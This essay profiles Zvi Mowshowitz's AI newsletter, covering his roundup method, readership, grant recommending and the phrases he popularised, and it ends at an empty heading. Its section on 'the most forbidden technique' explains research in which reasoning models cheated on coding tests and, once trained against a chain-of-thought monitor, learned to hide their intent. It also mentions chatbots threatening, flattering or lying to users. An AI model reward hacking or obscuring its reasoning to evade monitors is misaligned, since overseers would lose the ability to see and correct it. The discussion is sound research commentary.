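# Zvi Mowshowitz's influence as a chronicler of AI safety news

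## How the weekly roundups are made

Zvi Mowshowitz is an American writer who publishes Don't Worry About the Vase, a newsletter mainly about artificial intelligence. Its main feature is the roundup, a numbered weekly post in which he collects and comments on AI news. The first came out in February 2023 and the 197th on 3 December 2026. Much of his commentary is about the labs, the companies that build the most advanced AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A worry about existential risk underlies his commentary. This is the risk that AI kills everyone or permanently ends human control of the future.

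He came to the subject late in a varied career, which he described to McKenzie in *Bet on it*, an episode of the podcast Complex Systems. For about ten years he made his living playing and writing about the card game Magic: The Gathering, and Fortune later called him famous "in geek circles" as a champion of the game. After that he bet on sports, founded a personalised-medicine startup called MetaMed that did not work out, traded at the firm Jane Street and spent a year or so trading cryptocurrency. In early 2020 he began to write about Covid on a blog that had mostly been about how to reason well. The posts became weekly, and he found that hundreds of people relied on them so they could think about the pandemic less. He says he had worried about existential risk from AI since about 2007.

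### From Covid to AI

Mowshowitz switched from weekly Covid posts to weekly AI posts in about a week in February 2023. Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, was threatening users and declaring its love for them. In his Covid post of 16 February, Mowshowitz reported having half-joked that he would have to switch to weekly AI posts, and people took him at his word. *AI #1* (2023) appeared within days. On 23 February he ended the Covid series in a post on LessWrong, an online forum on reasoning and AI risk where his posts also appear (Zvi, 2023). He told McKenzie that he made the joke after that last Covid post, but he had already reported it in the post a week earlier. Under the last post, one reader asked him to keep up something weekly, and another thought his talents would be much better applied elsewhere. He has kept close to a weekly schedule, with the 197th roundup appearing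 about 197 weeks after the first.

The first roundup, *AI #1*, was more modest than later ones. Mowshowitz had a browser window full of tabs about Bing and set out to cover them along with the past week's other AI events. He left out most older news and nearly everything technical. He also called himself an amateur and told readers to skip around. The contents list, preserved in an archived copy on the writer Gwern's website, has twenty main headings, beginning with Sydney's outbursts and ending with the question of what would make the situation look safe.

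Two weeks later, in *AI #3*, he reported that the structure was settling. The post opened with a contents list and a summary, followed by sixteen sections on what was happening now, eight on how to avoid the destruction of everything of value, and one of jokes. He admitted that the border between the two main blocks was fuzzy. The About page of Don't Worry About the Vase still describes roughly that order: what language models are useful for, then everyday harms and benefits, then the week's products and deals, then catastrophic and existential risk. Most of the headings recur from week to week, so regular readers know where to look for jobs or copyright. Someone who stops halfway, however, gets the practical news and misses the part he thinks important. He says he hopes people stay for it, and he bolds the entries he considers unusually important.

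### From source to post

Mowshowitz works from whatever the labs, governments and researchers put out that week, and from what people say about it on X. His sources include papers, podcast interviews, proposed laws and system cards. A system card, also called a model card, is the document a lab publishes with a new model to report its safety tests and known risks.

Mowshowitz usually quotes a source at length and then gives his own argument. In *AI #3*, for example, he covered an experiment in which Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave writing tasks to 444 professionals and let half of them use ChatGPT, which cut the time taken by 0.8 standard deviations and raised quality by 0.4. He reproduced the paper's abstract and part of its discussion, then noted that two weeks later only 33% of the people who had been given ChatGPT were using it in their work. He concluded that the experimental task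 represented real jobs poorly, and suggested that generic judges had rewarded generic answers. Within a few paragraphs, a reader gets the finding, the evidence against reading too much into it, and his own guess, all clearly distinguished.

Much of the early roundups is other people's writing, which Mowshowitz compiles and credits. In *AI #1* he took most of the examples of Sydney's behaviour from a list that the researcher Evan Hubinger had posted on LessWrong, and said he was cutting it for length. He also reprinted a long comment by Gwern to explain how Microsoft could have released Sydney, because he thought Gwern was better at that kind of question.

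Mowshowitz said in November 2025 that he used AI for almost none of the writing itself, because he found its taste terrible and its suggestions awful. He did use it to build a browser extension that makes the table of contents, fills in many of the links, fixes capital letters in quotations and copies the post to WordPress. He also used a customised chatbot to search his past work for topics he had already covered. He thought AI models were good enough at spotting factual errors that he should always have them check his drafts, but he was not yet doing so.

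When a story gets too long for its section, Mowshowitz gives it a separate post. In *AI #3* he invited readers to tell him which sections they wanted to link to separately. By *AI #5* he had covered the open letter calling for a moratorium on training models more powerful than GPT-4 in another post earlier the same day, and he wrote that the weekly post was for the "tons of other stuff". The practice had gone further by April 2026, when he published one post on each of eleven consecutive weekdays, from 9 to 23 April. Three covered Anthropic's model Claude Mythos and three covered its Claude Opus 4.7, the first of these on the model card. Another covered an interview with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and pushed that week's roundup from Thursday to Friday.

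The roundup then points back to the separate posts. In *AI #194*, Mowshowitz (2026) named three big stories of the week and linked the full post on each, but still opened the table of contents with three entries beginning "Briefly on". Someone who reads only the roundups therefore gets only a short version of the largest stories, but fuller coverage of mid-sized ones.

### One week in December 2026

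Mowshowitz (2026) opened *AI #197* by saying he was just back from vacation, working a seven-day schedule and still behind. The first item was about cryptography. Three US government bodies had issued a joint statement on recent advances, and eight companies, including Apple, Google and OpenAI, had joined the government in urging a rapid move to post-quantum methods, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. He linked to both statements and to an X post by the head of the internet company Cloudflare, told readers to upgrade their cryptography, and put off full coverage until the situation was clearer.

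He then turned to stories he had already written up. He summed up OpenAI's model GPT-6.2 Astra in one sentence, as more intelligent but less useful in many ways, and said he was mostly still using Claude Opus 5.5. He noted a new essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on what AI legislation should contain, and OpenAI's proposal to track progress by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. He had also "finally" covered OpenAI's decision to allow some form of embedded outside evaluators. The bold links in the introduction lead to five of his other posts, including a monthly roundup of things other than AI and a post on charitable giving.

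Mowshowitz judged other items first and promised to cover them later. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, had published a paper on engineering AIs so that they would have no grounds to claim rights. He called the idea "extremely terrible", gave several reasons, and postponed the coverage to the following week. Both of his links for the paper go to posts on X, one of them by the center. Readers on 3 December got his opinion of the paper, and other people's reactions to it, before any account of its contents.

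The table of contents starts with the uses and failures of language models. It then covers Google's latest model, a safety evaluation of the Chinese lab DeepSeek, shopping agents on Black Friday, deepfakes, a copyright dispute involving Taylor Swift, hacking, and whether to major in computer science, followed by investment and forecasts. Mowshowitz doesn't reach the question that gave the issue its subtitle, "Beware the Handover," until the eighteenth entry, where he asks whether the labs have any plan for superintelligence other than letting it take charge. The next two entries, on the race between developers and on a California report about AI that he found excellent, are in bold.

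That eighteenth entry previewed a full post on the question, *Being Against Handoverism*, which Mowshowitz (2026) published the next day and traced back to AI #195, two weeks earlier. He argued there that every alternative he knew of was worse or unstable, unless people refrained from building superintelligent AI at all. The argument appeared in two roundups before it became an essay, and the essay is the source to cite for his view.

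### His rules, and who pays

*AI #1* describes Mowshowitz as an amateur, and McKenzie called him a "rogue journalist about AI". On the undated About page of Don't Worry About the Vase, he considers himself a journalist, but with rules kinder to sources than usual. Sources can speak off the record, anonymously or on background. They can also request this after speaking, which he warns other journalists will not allow, but he won't withdraw what he has already published. If he thinks someone should have meant a remark to be confidential, he asks. He also tries not to reveal secrets through what he declines to say. People can ask him to stop naming them altogether, and he tries to do so unless they are too involved in events.

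His rules on quotation are looser than a newspaper's. He corrects obvious typos and capitalisation, adds or removes paragraph breaks, shortens passages, and turns running text into numbered lists. He marks gaps with an ellipsis and sometimes marks paraphrases with square brackets, but he says that his changes will typically be unmarked and that readers should check the original where it matters. He tries to signal how far he trusts each source. He does not promise full fact-checking, citing its cost, his wish to keep everything free, and what he calls the speed premium, the value of publishing quickly even if that means more errors to correct later. When someone reports a mistake, he tries to fix the online version. The email has gone out by then, so he advises anyone who wants the most accurate text to read the website version. He may also correct a mistake that matters in a later post.

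All of Mowshowitz's posts are free, and paid subscribers get nothing extra except the knowledge that they supported him. He asks people not to subscribe unless they can afford it. He also sells his time at $1,000 an hour with a two-hour minimum, or $500 an hour for non-commercial projects that he considers clearly beneficial. Clients can use the hours to commission a post. He estimates that a post takes about three hours when he already knows what he wants to say, which would cost $3,000 at the full rate. He says he will not take jobs that do net harm, and that he is not under any secrecy agreement whose existence he could not reveal. The page has no rule about labelling commissioned posts, though a newspaper would be expected to have one.

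The roundups are strong evidence of what a well-informed and opinionated observer knew and thought in a given week, because Mowshowitz wrote them before he knew how things would turn out and linked most of his sources. They are weaker evidence of anyone's exact words. Most of his edits to quotations are surely harmless, but a historian cannot see them, and if the original post on X has disappeared, his edited copy may be the only one left. The absence of a person or an incident doesn't prove much either, since he may not have known, he may have run out of time, or someone may have asked him to leave it out.

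Copies of the same roundup can also differ. Subscribers' inboxes hold the text as first sent, the Substack site has the latest version, and the copies on WordPress and LessWrong may include only some of the later edits. A careful citation would include which copy was used and the date it was last viewed.

### Errors and complaints

The first roundup still contains errors. It described one user's request to Sydney as a translation from Russian, but a reader pointed out that the request was for a translation into Ukrainian. The Substack version now has a bracketed note saying that the text is Ukrainian, but it still calls the request a translation from Russian. The archived WordPress copy doesn't have the note. In a heading, both copies also misspell the name of Marvin von Hagen, who had published the chatbot's rules, though they spell it correctly just below.

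Slips of this size turn up in recent posts too. The monthly roundup for April 2026 originally had "April 2025" in its title. In *AI #197*, the links on the title of Amodei's essay and on OpenAI's perplexity measure lead to the same post, whose URL refers only to the perplexity measure. The post may cover both, but readers have to click to find out. None of these slips misleads anyone about AI, and a handful of them is weak evidence of how often he gets something important wrong.

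His treatment of Huang is more serious. In both the introduction and the table of contents of *AI #194*, he stated as fact that a person close to Huang was a Chinese spy. Huang disputes that the person is a Chinese asset, and NPR later that month described the person's ties to Chinese intelligence as suspected. Mowshowitz undertakes to signal his doubts about sourcing, and he should have done so there, for readers who see only the headlines. Three weeks later, on the day of Huang's Senate hearing, he used other people's reports in *AI #197* to summarise the testimony as mostly not knowing or not recalling. PBS News reported that Huang had also apologised for falling short of company standards and testified that he now believed computers with Nvidia chips were being smuggled. "Mostly" may still be fair, but writing quickly produces summaries like this, and someone writing about the hearing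 should start from the transcript.

Mowshowitz says there will be errors of fact and logic, and that he is not sure whether he makes too many or too few. This is how a trader might see it, since a writer who never made a mistake would be checking too much and publishing too late. The argument works better for a reader who wants to know by Thursday what happened that week than for someone who finds the post three years later and has no use for the speed.

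Mowshowitz mostly addressed the roundups' length before readers complained about it. *AI #1* says twice that "Long Post is Long". In *AI #3* he called that roundup "another giant post" and said he would have to learn to make deeper cuts if the news did not slow down. It did not, and his separate posts have spread the length over the week more than they have reduced it. He told McKenzie that he writes "a metric ton of words" and expects people to pick and choose. The day after *AI #194*, he was due to give a conference talk in Washington on how to keep up with AI on a limited time budget. He has also said that short pieces take him far more work per word, which helps explain why he writes long ones on a weekly deadline.

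The mixing of news and opinion drew objections from the start. Readers of *AI #1* disputed Mowshowitz's view that Google's shares were a good buy. One objected to his claim that AI might wipe out "all value in the universe", since alien civilisations might survive it, and another argued that delaying AI would condemn people it might have saved from ageing. Mowshowitz had warned in the same post that he would sometimes state his views without explaining or defending them. He hoped to make his level of confidence clear, and told readers to do their own thinking. He has never offered the roundups as neutral, and in most items the quotation and the comment are easy to tell apart. His opinions also shape what he leaves out, postpones or sets in bold, but this is harder to notice, and readers who rely on him instead of following the news themselves have little to check his choices against.

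## Who reads and cites him

Mowshowitz's influence can mean attention, use or effect. Attention means that people read or listen to him, and subscriber counts are evidence of it. Use means that people cite him or rely on him, as the podcast host Nathan Labenz did in *Pick Your Poison*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution, when he had Mowshowitz on for the eleventh time to make sense of recent AI news. Effect means that a decision or an argument changed because of him. An example would be if a charity got a grant that it would not have got without his recommendation. Attention is the easiest of these to document, though even here the figures are poor.

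### How many people read him

YesPress' *Zvi Mowshowitz*, an online profile from spring 2026, gives the most specific subscriber figure for Don't Worry About the Vase, more than 33,000 on Substack, but cites no source for it. The profile is also careless about at least one date, placing his turn to AI in "2022+" although the first roundup came out in February 2023.

His own remarks are consistent with a number of that size but don't confirm it. In *On Writing 3*, which he posted on LessWrong under his first name, Zvi, he compared himself with the economics blogger Noah Smith, who has more than 300,000 subscribers, and said that he had a lot fewer, without giving a number. Since every post is free, any total will include people who signed up once and now delete the emails. It will also leave out people who read the copies on WordPress and LessWrong without subscribing.

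Third-party profiles from the same spring gave him about 37,500 followers on X. That count is an even weaker measure of how many people read the roundups, because someone can follow him for his short posts and never open a long one.

Substack also shows counts under each post, normally of likes, comments and shares. *AI #196* had 38, 8 and 1 in a copy saved soon after it came out, while an October post about Anthropic had 106, 44 and 8. The copies were saved at different intervals after publication, so the comparison is rough, but an argument about one company could plausibly draw more reaction than a digest of thirty subjects. Even 106 likes is about one for every 300 subscribers, if the YesPress figure is right. Most of his readers evidently don't like, comment or share, and the few who do may not be typical.

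LessWrong's scores mostly measure one community's approval, and they aren't a count of voters because the site gives more weight to the votes of established members. Its moderators also choose some posts to promote, which they call curating. The moderator who announced the curation of *On Writing 3* described Mowshowitz as a successful writer and said the post felt like permission to stop forcing out quick, bad first drafts. This is a first-hand report of a small effect on a reader, but it concerns how to write rather than AI.

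A reader commenting on Zvi's *AI 157 Burn the Boats* called the blog "extremely valuable" but said its least valuable posts were the ones reacting to a new model within a week of its release. Those are the posts where publishing quickly matters most to Zvi, but the reader preferred to wait and wanted fewer of them, even if nothing replaced them.

Mowshowitz doesn't think the size of his audience matters much. In the comparison with Smith, he said he had fewer subscribers largely because he doesn't try to maximise them. He believes that impact follows a power law, with a very small share of readers accounting for most of it, and he wants to bring "key things to the key people who will act on that". This belief is convenient for him because he has the smaller audience, but it is also plausible for AI, where a few companies and governments make many of the important decisions. However, this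 kind of influence is hard to check, because the evidence would have to come from those few people, and he doesn't name them.

### Researchers and lab staff

People at the labs appear in Mowshowitz's posts all the time, often when they are talking to someone else. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) reprinted "in the interest of public record" a long reply by Anthropic's Dario Amodei to Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company. He summarised the exchange, said where he agreed, and told readers they could skip the full text. The post is useful to anyone who wants both sides in one place, but it isn't evidence that Amodei reads him.

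Dean Ball is a slightly better case. Ball wrote a newsletter, went to work in the White House and by August 2026 was head of strategic futures at OpenAI. Mowshowitz opened the August interview with Labenz by attacking a post in which Ball had predicted that things would probably go extremely well "with even moderate prudence". This shows only that Mowshowitz reads Ball, but in *On Writing 3* he introduced a discussion of how long is too long for a post by joking that he was asking for a friend named Dean Ball. The two seem to know each other, and Ball may well read him, but this doesn't show that Ball relies on his work.

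Research papers that rely on Mowshowitz's posts are hard to find, but this is weaker evidence against his influence than it sounds. Citation databases are built around journals and preprints and handle newsletters badly. Researchers and reporters who find an experiment through a well-linked roundup will also normally cite the experiment and not the roundup, so much of the use people make of his work probably leaves no trace.

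Researchers outside the labs have the most to gain from his coverage of system cards. Labenz told him that auditors of AI companies had said for years that their first priority was to be invited back, which gives them a reason to go easy. Mowshowitz was less worried than Labenz expected. He argued that if a lab's card reports good honesty scores and users find within 48 hours that the model lies, the lab has fooled "the twenty people who read model cards" for a day and made enemies of them. He was joking about the number, but few of his subscribers, who probably number in the tens of thousands, would open a system card without his coverage. He reads the cards when they come out and writes about them at length.

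### Journalists

Mowshowitz has written one article for The New York Times, and he says it made no visible difference to his subscriber graph. He says this matches a chart by Lulu Cheng Meservey of new sales after different kinds of publicity, in which national outlets did little and Substack newsletters did relatively well. Another newsletter writer was surprised, because a link in the Times had brought them about fifty times as many subscribers as a median day.

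Both accounts can be true, since readers who enjoy an article have no particular reason to look for its author's newsletter. Zvi also wasn't seeking subscribers. He says he wrote the article so that he could write later ones that would get a key message across, and that the paper reaches important people who are otherwise hard to reach. The flat graph is good evidence that the article brought him few new regular readers, but it cannot show whether an official or an executive read the article and remembered it.

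Mowshowitz's links save reporters time, but reporters also have reason not to quote him, because almost all the links lead to what other people have already published. The writer Jasmine Sun may hold fifty conversations about one topic. Comparing himself with her, Mowshowitz said he did not know that he had ever held even two, and that he should go to the sources more often. A reporter who finds something in one of his roundups will therefore usually find an earlier source behind it and quote that. His opinions are the one thing reporters can get only from him, and podcast hosts have sought them much more visibly than newspapers have.

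### Policy staff

Most of the public evidence that policy staff rely on Mowshowitz comes from Mowshowitz himself. In *On Writing 3*, he responded to Smith's worry that bloggers are losing influence by pointing to Ball's move to the White House. He said that some people in the administration are very aware of opinion on Substack and X, and that he had also had "various doors opened" for him. In *AI #196*, his Thanksgiving post, Mowshowitz (2026) was grateful that many people were listening to his advice "in both public and private". He did not name any official, aide or think tank as relying on him in either piece.

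There may be good reasons for that. An aide who takes advice from a blogger with strong views on AI risk might not want colleagues to know. Discretion may suit Mowshowitz too, since he warned in *On Writing 3* that the wrong adversarial framing can turn the administration against a writer. But a writer with a few friendly contacts and no effect on policy could give the same account, so these remarks are evidence that he has access, but not much evidence of what resulted from it.

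AI:AM's *Zvi Mowshowitz*, a guest page for a morning show about AI, lists him on a year-end programme in December 2025 with Ball and Alex Bores, a New York legislator who sponsored a state bill on AI safety. A shared guest list doesn't show that either man uses Mowshowitz's work.

His talk at The Takeoff, a conference in Washington in November 2026, is a little more informative because it was about keeping up with AI on a limited time budget. Whoever arranged it thought attendees would want help with this from him in particular. Mowshowitz announced the talk the day before he travelled, so we can't learn from the announcement who came or whether any of them changed what they read.

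### Long interviews

Podcasts are the clearest public sign that other people in the field rely on his judgement. Rob Wiblin interviewed him at length in 2024 for 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on careers with social impact, and introduced him as someone who had spent as much time as anyone following AI. Wiblin also asked him about nearly every part of the subject, which is stronger evidence than the introduction because hosts like to praise their guests.

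The audience for any one episode is hard to know. The Future of Life Institute Podcast episode *Understanding AI Agents* covered AI models that flatter their users and the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. About ten months after it came out, the hosting site Zencastr showed 4,600 plays. The total was probably higher, because most people listen to podcasts through other apps.

The podcast *The Cognitive Revolution* has interviewed him most often. *Zvi Mowshowitz on Longer Timelines, RL-induced Doom* followed the release of GPT-5 and covered topics including chip exports to China and which safety work donors should fund. *Zvi's Mic Works!* covered job losses, Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of War and AI systems that improve themselves. The eleventh interview, recorded on 4 August 2026, lasted almost three hours, and the episode notes call him "the closest thing the field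 has to a running chronicle". Mowshowitz also told the host, Nathan Labenz, that he now had an AI model check his finished posts for errors and weak arguments, which he had not been doing the previous November.

Labenz asks Mowshowitz for summaries, but also brings him other people's arguments to test. In August, one came from David Dalrymple, a safety researcher known as Davidad, who had cut his estimate of the chance that AI leads to catastrophe from around 70% to under 5%. Davidad reasoned that training a model on a written set of principles tends to make it good, while heavy training on tasks with checkable answers tends to make it bad, and that customers' reactions would push developers towards the first method.

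Mowshowitz had some sympathy with this. He thinks that training on principles fails later and less stupidly than the alternative, and he places much of his hope in it. But Anthropic trains its Claude models this way, and they have still misbehaved. He also did not expect every developer to adopt a better method just because it was better, and he doubted that customers punish bad behaviour. Many people loved OpenAI's GPT-4o although it flattered them absurdly, and people kept using the company's o3 although it lied, because it was the best reasoning model available.

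His last objection was that Davidad could be right about how to train a model and still be far too optimistic about the outcome. Suppose there is a 95% chance that advanced AI is aligned, meaning that it reliably does what people intend. If unaligned AI would be catastrophic, the remaining 5% is only the minimum risk, because aligned AIs working for rival owners could still compete for resources until people had no power left. If the chance of that were 20%, to take an invented figure, the total risk would be 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.20, or 24%.

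Listeners hear a researcher's argument and a considered reply to it within a few minutes, and Labenz clearly trusts Mowshowitz to provide the reply. The interview doesn't show whether the reply influenced Davidad or anyone at a lab.

### Recommending grants

Mowshowitz also has influence that doesn't depend on readers, because he helps direct money. In *AI #196* he was thankful to have "become trusted to distribute remarkably large amounts of money" to causes he believes in, though he gave no figure. A week later, in *AI #197*, he told readers who wanted to donate that it was best to take the time to choose for themselves. He directed people with substantial sums and no time to Lightcone Commons, and noted that he is a recommender there, advising on where the money should go.

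When Mowshowitz recommends a grant to a donor who already trusts him, he skips most of what an essay has to do, which is find a reader, persuade them and get them to act. The money can pay for researchers or campaigners who have never read one of his roundups, and their work may affect people who have never heard of him. This is probably his most direct influence in the strict sense, and it would be the easiest to check. A list of the grants made on his advice, with the amounts, would show much of it, although some recipients would have found the money elsewhere.

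The role creates a conflict of interest. Mowshowitz reports on and judges AI safety organisations, many of which depend on donations. Their staff have a reason to keep him well informed, to praise him, and to hesitate before criticising him in public. He in turn may find it awkward to write that a group he recommended has done poor work. These pressures can exist even when everyone acts in good faith. They also affect how much weight to give praise from the field, since some of those offering it may hope for a grant.

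His disclosure in *AI #197* properly addresses the simplest part of the problem, that he was sending donors to a fund he advises. The harder part comes up whenever he writes about a group he has recommended or might recommend, because someone who reads only that post won't see a disclosure he made in a post about giving. A short note beside each such item would help. His Giving Tuesday post also combined donation advice with an update from Balsa Research, a policy think tank he founded. That is fine as long as readers know the think tank is his.

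### Other newsletters

Readers who find Mowshowitz's posts too long have several alternatives. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes Import AI, which covers a handful of developments per issue. *Import AI 467* lists three subjects in its title and opens with a prototype computer virus that uses AI models to break into machines and then runs those models on the machines' own chips. Clark describes Import AI as a newsletter about AI research, and it suits readers who want a few results explained. Mowshowitz's *AI #194* had 35 sections, including ones on antitrust, hacking and jokes.

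Transformer is closer to ordinary journalism. Its reporters and editors write news and analysis for people who follow AI policy, and an article usually covers one subject at a manageable length. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter is shorter still. In it, the center's staff explain a few stories at a time without assuming a technical background.

None of these writers is a disinterested observer of AI. Clark helped found one of the companies his readers most need to judge, and the Center for AI Safety has its own research and policy positions to promote. Mowshowitz is independent of both, and in *AI #197* he attacked a paper from the center in terms its own newsletter would be unlikely to use. Someone with ten minutes a week is still better served by the center's newsletter or Clark's. Mowshowitz suits people who need to know what they would otherwise miss and can spend much of a Thursday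 reading him.

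## Phrases he spread

People can use Mowshowitz's phrases without linking to him, so the spread of those phrases may show use of his work that citations miss. But he also repeats phrases that others invented. "Mundane utility" is probably his own, at least as a term about AI. "Notkilleveryoneism" most likely came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned about extinction from AI for about two decades. "The most forbidden technique" is Mowshowitz's name for a danger that others had already described.

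### Mundane utility

Mowshowitz uses "mundane utility" to mean the everyday usefulness of language models, such as fixing a program or drafting a letter. He contrasts this with what far more powerful systems might do, including killing everyone. He doesn't mean it as an insult, since he uses these models heavily himself. A typical case is the experiment he covered in *AI #3*, in which ChatGPT helped professionals write faster and better.

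The phrase "mundane utility" helps Mowshowitz separate how useful a model is now from how dangerous its successors might be, two questions that people often confuse. A very useful model can have very dangerous successors, and a model can be useless for some job without giving us much evidence about later ones. A chatbot that invents a legal citation fails at mundane utility, but this is weak evidence about whether anyone could control a much more capable system.

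During 2023, "mundane utility" became part of two regular headings near the top of Mowshowitz's roundups, "Language Models Offer Mundane Utility" and "Language Models Don't Offer Mundane Utility". These headings are the earliest clear evidence of the phrase as a fixed term. Somebody had surely combined the two ordinary words before, so he can take credit only for using the phrase regularly about AI.

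"Mundane utility" is such an ordinary phrase that its spread is hard to trace. Someone new to it who sees it in another writer's post will take it for a plain description, and the writer may have meant it as one. There are few clear, dated cases of other people using it as a term, with or without credit, and it seems to have stayed mostly among his readers.

### Notkilleveryoneism

"Notkilleveryoneism" is a blunt name for work on preventing AI from killing everyone. The older names were ambiguous. "AI safety" could also mean stopping self-driving cars from crashing, and companies had begun to use "alignment" for making a chatbot better at what customers wanted. "Notkilleveryoneism" would be hard to use for either purpose.

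Yudkowsky is the most likely source of the new word. One critic on LessWrong complained that he had led a campaign to replace "AI safety" and "AI alignment" with it, and thought it unsuitable and not widely adopted. Leading a campaign for the word doesn't prove that he coined it, but there is no comparable evidence for Mowshowitz.

The earliest dated example found of "AI NotKillEveryoneism" is Mowshowitz's, in a slightly different form. Around New Year 2023, looking back at his posts of 2022, he wrote that "AI Dontkilleveryoneism" was an important cause and that he still knew of no simple, quick explanation of why. He didn't explain the word, which suggests that he expected readers to know it or work it out. A participant in a LessWrong discussion of what to call the field also used this variant, and wanted to rename the AI Alignment Forum, a site for technical research, to some easier-to-say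 version of "The Technical Research for AIdontkilleveryoneism Forum". By the spring Mowshowitz was using the "not" form too, and complained of "Bad AI NotKillEveryoneism takes" in the reaction to an article by Yudkowsky in Time.

By spring 2023, other people were using "AI notkilleveryoneism" without crediting Mowshowitz. A post of 21 March that MIRI (2023) published describes a class of "AI notkilleveryoneism (alignment) problem", with the older word in brackets. Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, so its staff could have taken the word from him rather than from Mowshowitz. Seven weeks later, Worley (2023) used the word as the title of a post, *AI Notkilleveryoneism*, without defining it. The post welcomed a new openness about the danger after an open letter had called for a pause in AI development. Worley thought the name understated the stakes, but wrote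 that it still felt weird to say they were higher than "merely killing all humans".

The blogger nostalgebraist objected that "notkilleveryoneism" was a loaded name, since nobody would want to be a "not-notkilleveryoneist". He also thought it used ordinary words in an unusual sense. Everyone now alive will probably die eventually, with or without AI, and he took the people who use the word to be mainly concerned with the distant future. *Response to nostalgebraist*, a LessWrong post by a self-described doomer, answers that people can dislike the future AI would build without humans and also not want AI to murder them and their children. Its author sees nothing wrong with leading with the reason most people share.

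That deals with the charge of hidden motives, but a commenter under the post objected to the word "everyone". The commenter thought an AI takeover would probably not kill literally everyone, because the AI might be slightly kind or have reasons to trade, but still saw a substantial chance of at least a billion deaths. Someone who mainly wants to know whether their family would survive could reasonably feel misled by a name that implies everyone would die. Mowshowitz didn't create this problem, but he repeated it each time he used the word.

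"Notkilleveryoneism" spread more widely than "mundane utility" and gave an X account, AI Notkilleveryoneism Memes, its name. It never replaced "AI safety", though, and governments seem unlikely to adopt it.

### The most forbidden technique

In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, from March 2025, Mowshowitz gave that name to "training an AI using interpretability techniques", meaning tools for finding out how a model reaches its answers. His rule is that if a model produces an output X by some method M, and developers inspect M with a tool T, they may train the model on X but never on M or T. Developers need T to detect misbehavior, and a model trained against T may learn to hide the misbehavior instead of stopping it.

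For example, suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a programming task. It does 60 honestly and cheats in 40, of which the monitor catches 30. If training removes only those 30, the true rate of cheating falls from 40% to about 14%, while the rate the developers see falls from 30% to zero. This is real progress. But if cheating earns more reward than honest work, further training will favour the cheats that the monitor misses, and the developers won't be able to see the problem grow.

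Mowshowitz was describing *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, an OpenAI paper by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues. The researchers studied models that write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In coding tasks the models sometimes cheated, for example by making a program exit early to get around its tests. The researchers had a second model read the reasoning and flag the cheating. This worked far better than monitoring only the models' actions, even when the second model was weaker than the one it was checking.

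The researchers then made the monitor's verdict part of the reward. Early in training, this produced a model that was more capable than the comparison model and cheated no more. Later, the model learned to cheat while writing harmless-looking reasoning. OpenAI's own summary, *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), reports that penalising "bad thoughts" failed to stop most of the misbehaviour and made models hide their intent.

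The idea predates the experiment. In his post, Mowshowitz quotes a sentence Yudkowsky wrote in 2022: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." He also quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, who said people had speculated about the effect since at least 2023. Mowshowitz had expected roughly the result OpenAI got, and he added a memorable name and a stricter rule to the existing idea.

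OpenAI had recommended against strong, direct pressure on the chain of thought until researchers understood it better. Mowshowitz extended this advice to every inspection tool and said "never". He also conceded that the rule is very hard to keep. If developers use a monitor to find a loophole and then close it, the cheats that survive will tend to be the ones the monitor missed. Taken literally, "never" would stop developers from acting on much of what they learn from a monitor, which would leave little point in having one. Although the name doesn't suggest it, he seems to have meant something closer to a budget, since he also called this kind of pressure "precious" and told developers to use it wisely.

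Other people soon took up the phrase "the most forbidden technique". Long credited him and quoted his definition in *Can Reasoning Models Avoid the Most Forbidden Technique*. In about August 2025, a commenter called ctoth used the phrase without credit on the programmers' forum Hacker News, asking how "preventative steering", which alters a model's internal state during training, could be anything other than "the most-forbidden technique". Another commenter replied that the method adds a fixed adjustment, worked out beforehand, and doesn't reward the model for getting past a detector. ctoth also explained the reason for the rule, saying that developers who feed what they learn from interpretability back into training risk losing the interpretability.

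The label "most forbidden technique" played a larger part in an argument about Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, an essay from February 2026, proposes using such tools to choose what a model learns from each example. For instance, a model might learn arithmetic from a text written in pirate talk without learning the pirate talk. Satya Benson, in *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* (2026), thought this looked like the most forbidden technique. A commenter on the post wrote that choosing among lessons might differ from punishing bad thoughts, but didn't claim to know whether the difference was enough.

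A probe is a small detector that reads a model's internal activity, and Goodfire accepted that simple versions of "training against a probe" fail. In its work on reducing false statements, it ran the probe on a frozen copy of the model, so that the model in training couldn't alter the activity the probe read. The probe still worked on the trained model after billions of tokens (words or parts of words) of training. Goodfire also suggested training with one set of tools and testing with another. That would preserve an independent check if the two sets don't fail together, which someone would have to test.

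*It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026), by an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, objects to the label. The post describes a common belief in the field that any use of interpretability in training is "the most forbidden technique". Its author argues that all training applies pressure to some imperfect measure of good behaviour, and that researchers should test whether pressure on a model's internals does more harm than pressure on its answers. Replying to a commenter, the author admitted to being "pretty scared" of making promising research taboo because of untested assumptions.

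Critics in the comments said their target was narrower. They feared Goodfire would sell the method to frontier labs, which might then lose their last independent check on a model. One expected labs to adopt any useful method unless someone had already proved it harmful, and thought this put the burden of proof on the wrong side. Both positions are reasonable, and they conflict less than the label "most forbidden" suggests, because it covers two different cases. A small experiment to see whether a probe survives training is a good idea, but training a model that millions of people will use the same way, with no other way to check it, would be reckless.

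The argument shows that specialists use the phrase, including some who dislike it. It is weaker evidence that he changed anyone's mind, because the critics could have got the same worry from Yudkowsky or OpenAI. He can't have prompted OpenAI's recommendation, since he was writing about it. Papers and labs don't seem to have adopted the name either. Baker and colleagues called the result "obfuscated reward hacking", and Goodfire discussed the danger in terms of probes. Later in 2026, the name was familiar enough online that when Goodfire offered a training product based on the method, people on X joked that "at long last, we have implemented the Most Forbidden Technique".

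Few of his coinages spread that far. In the same post, Zvi used "unhint" for information that makes a problem easier to solve by showing why it is harder than people thought. The idea is useful, but hardly anyone else seems to use the word.

### The weekly headings

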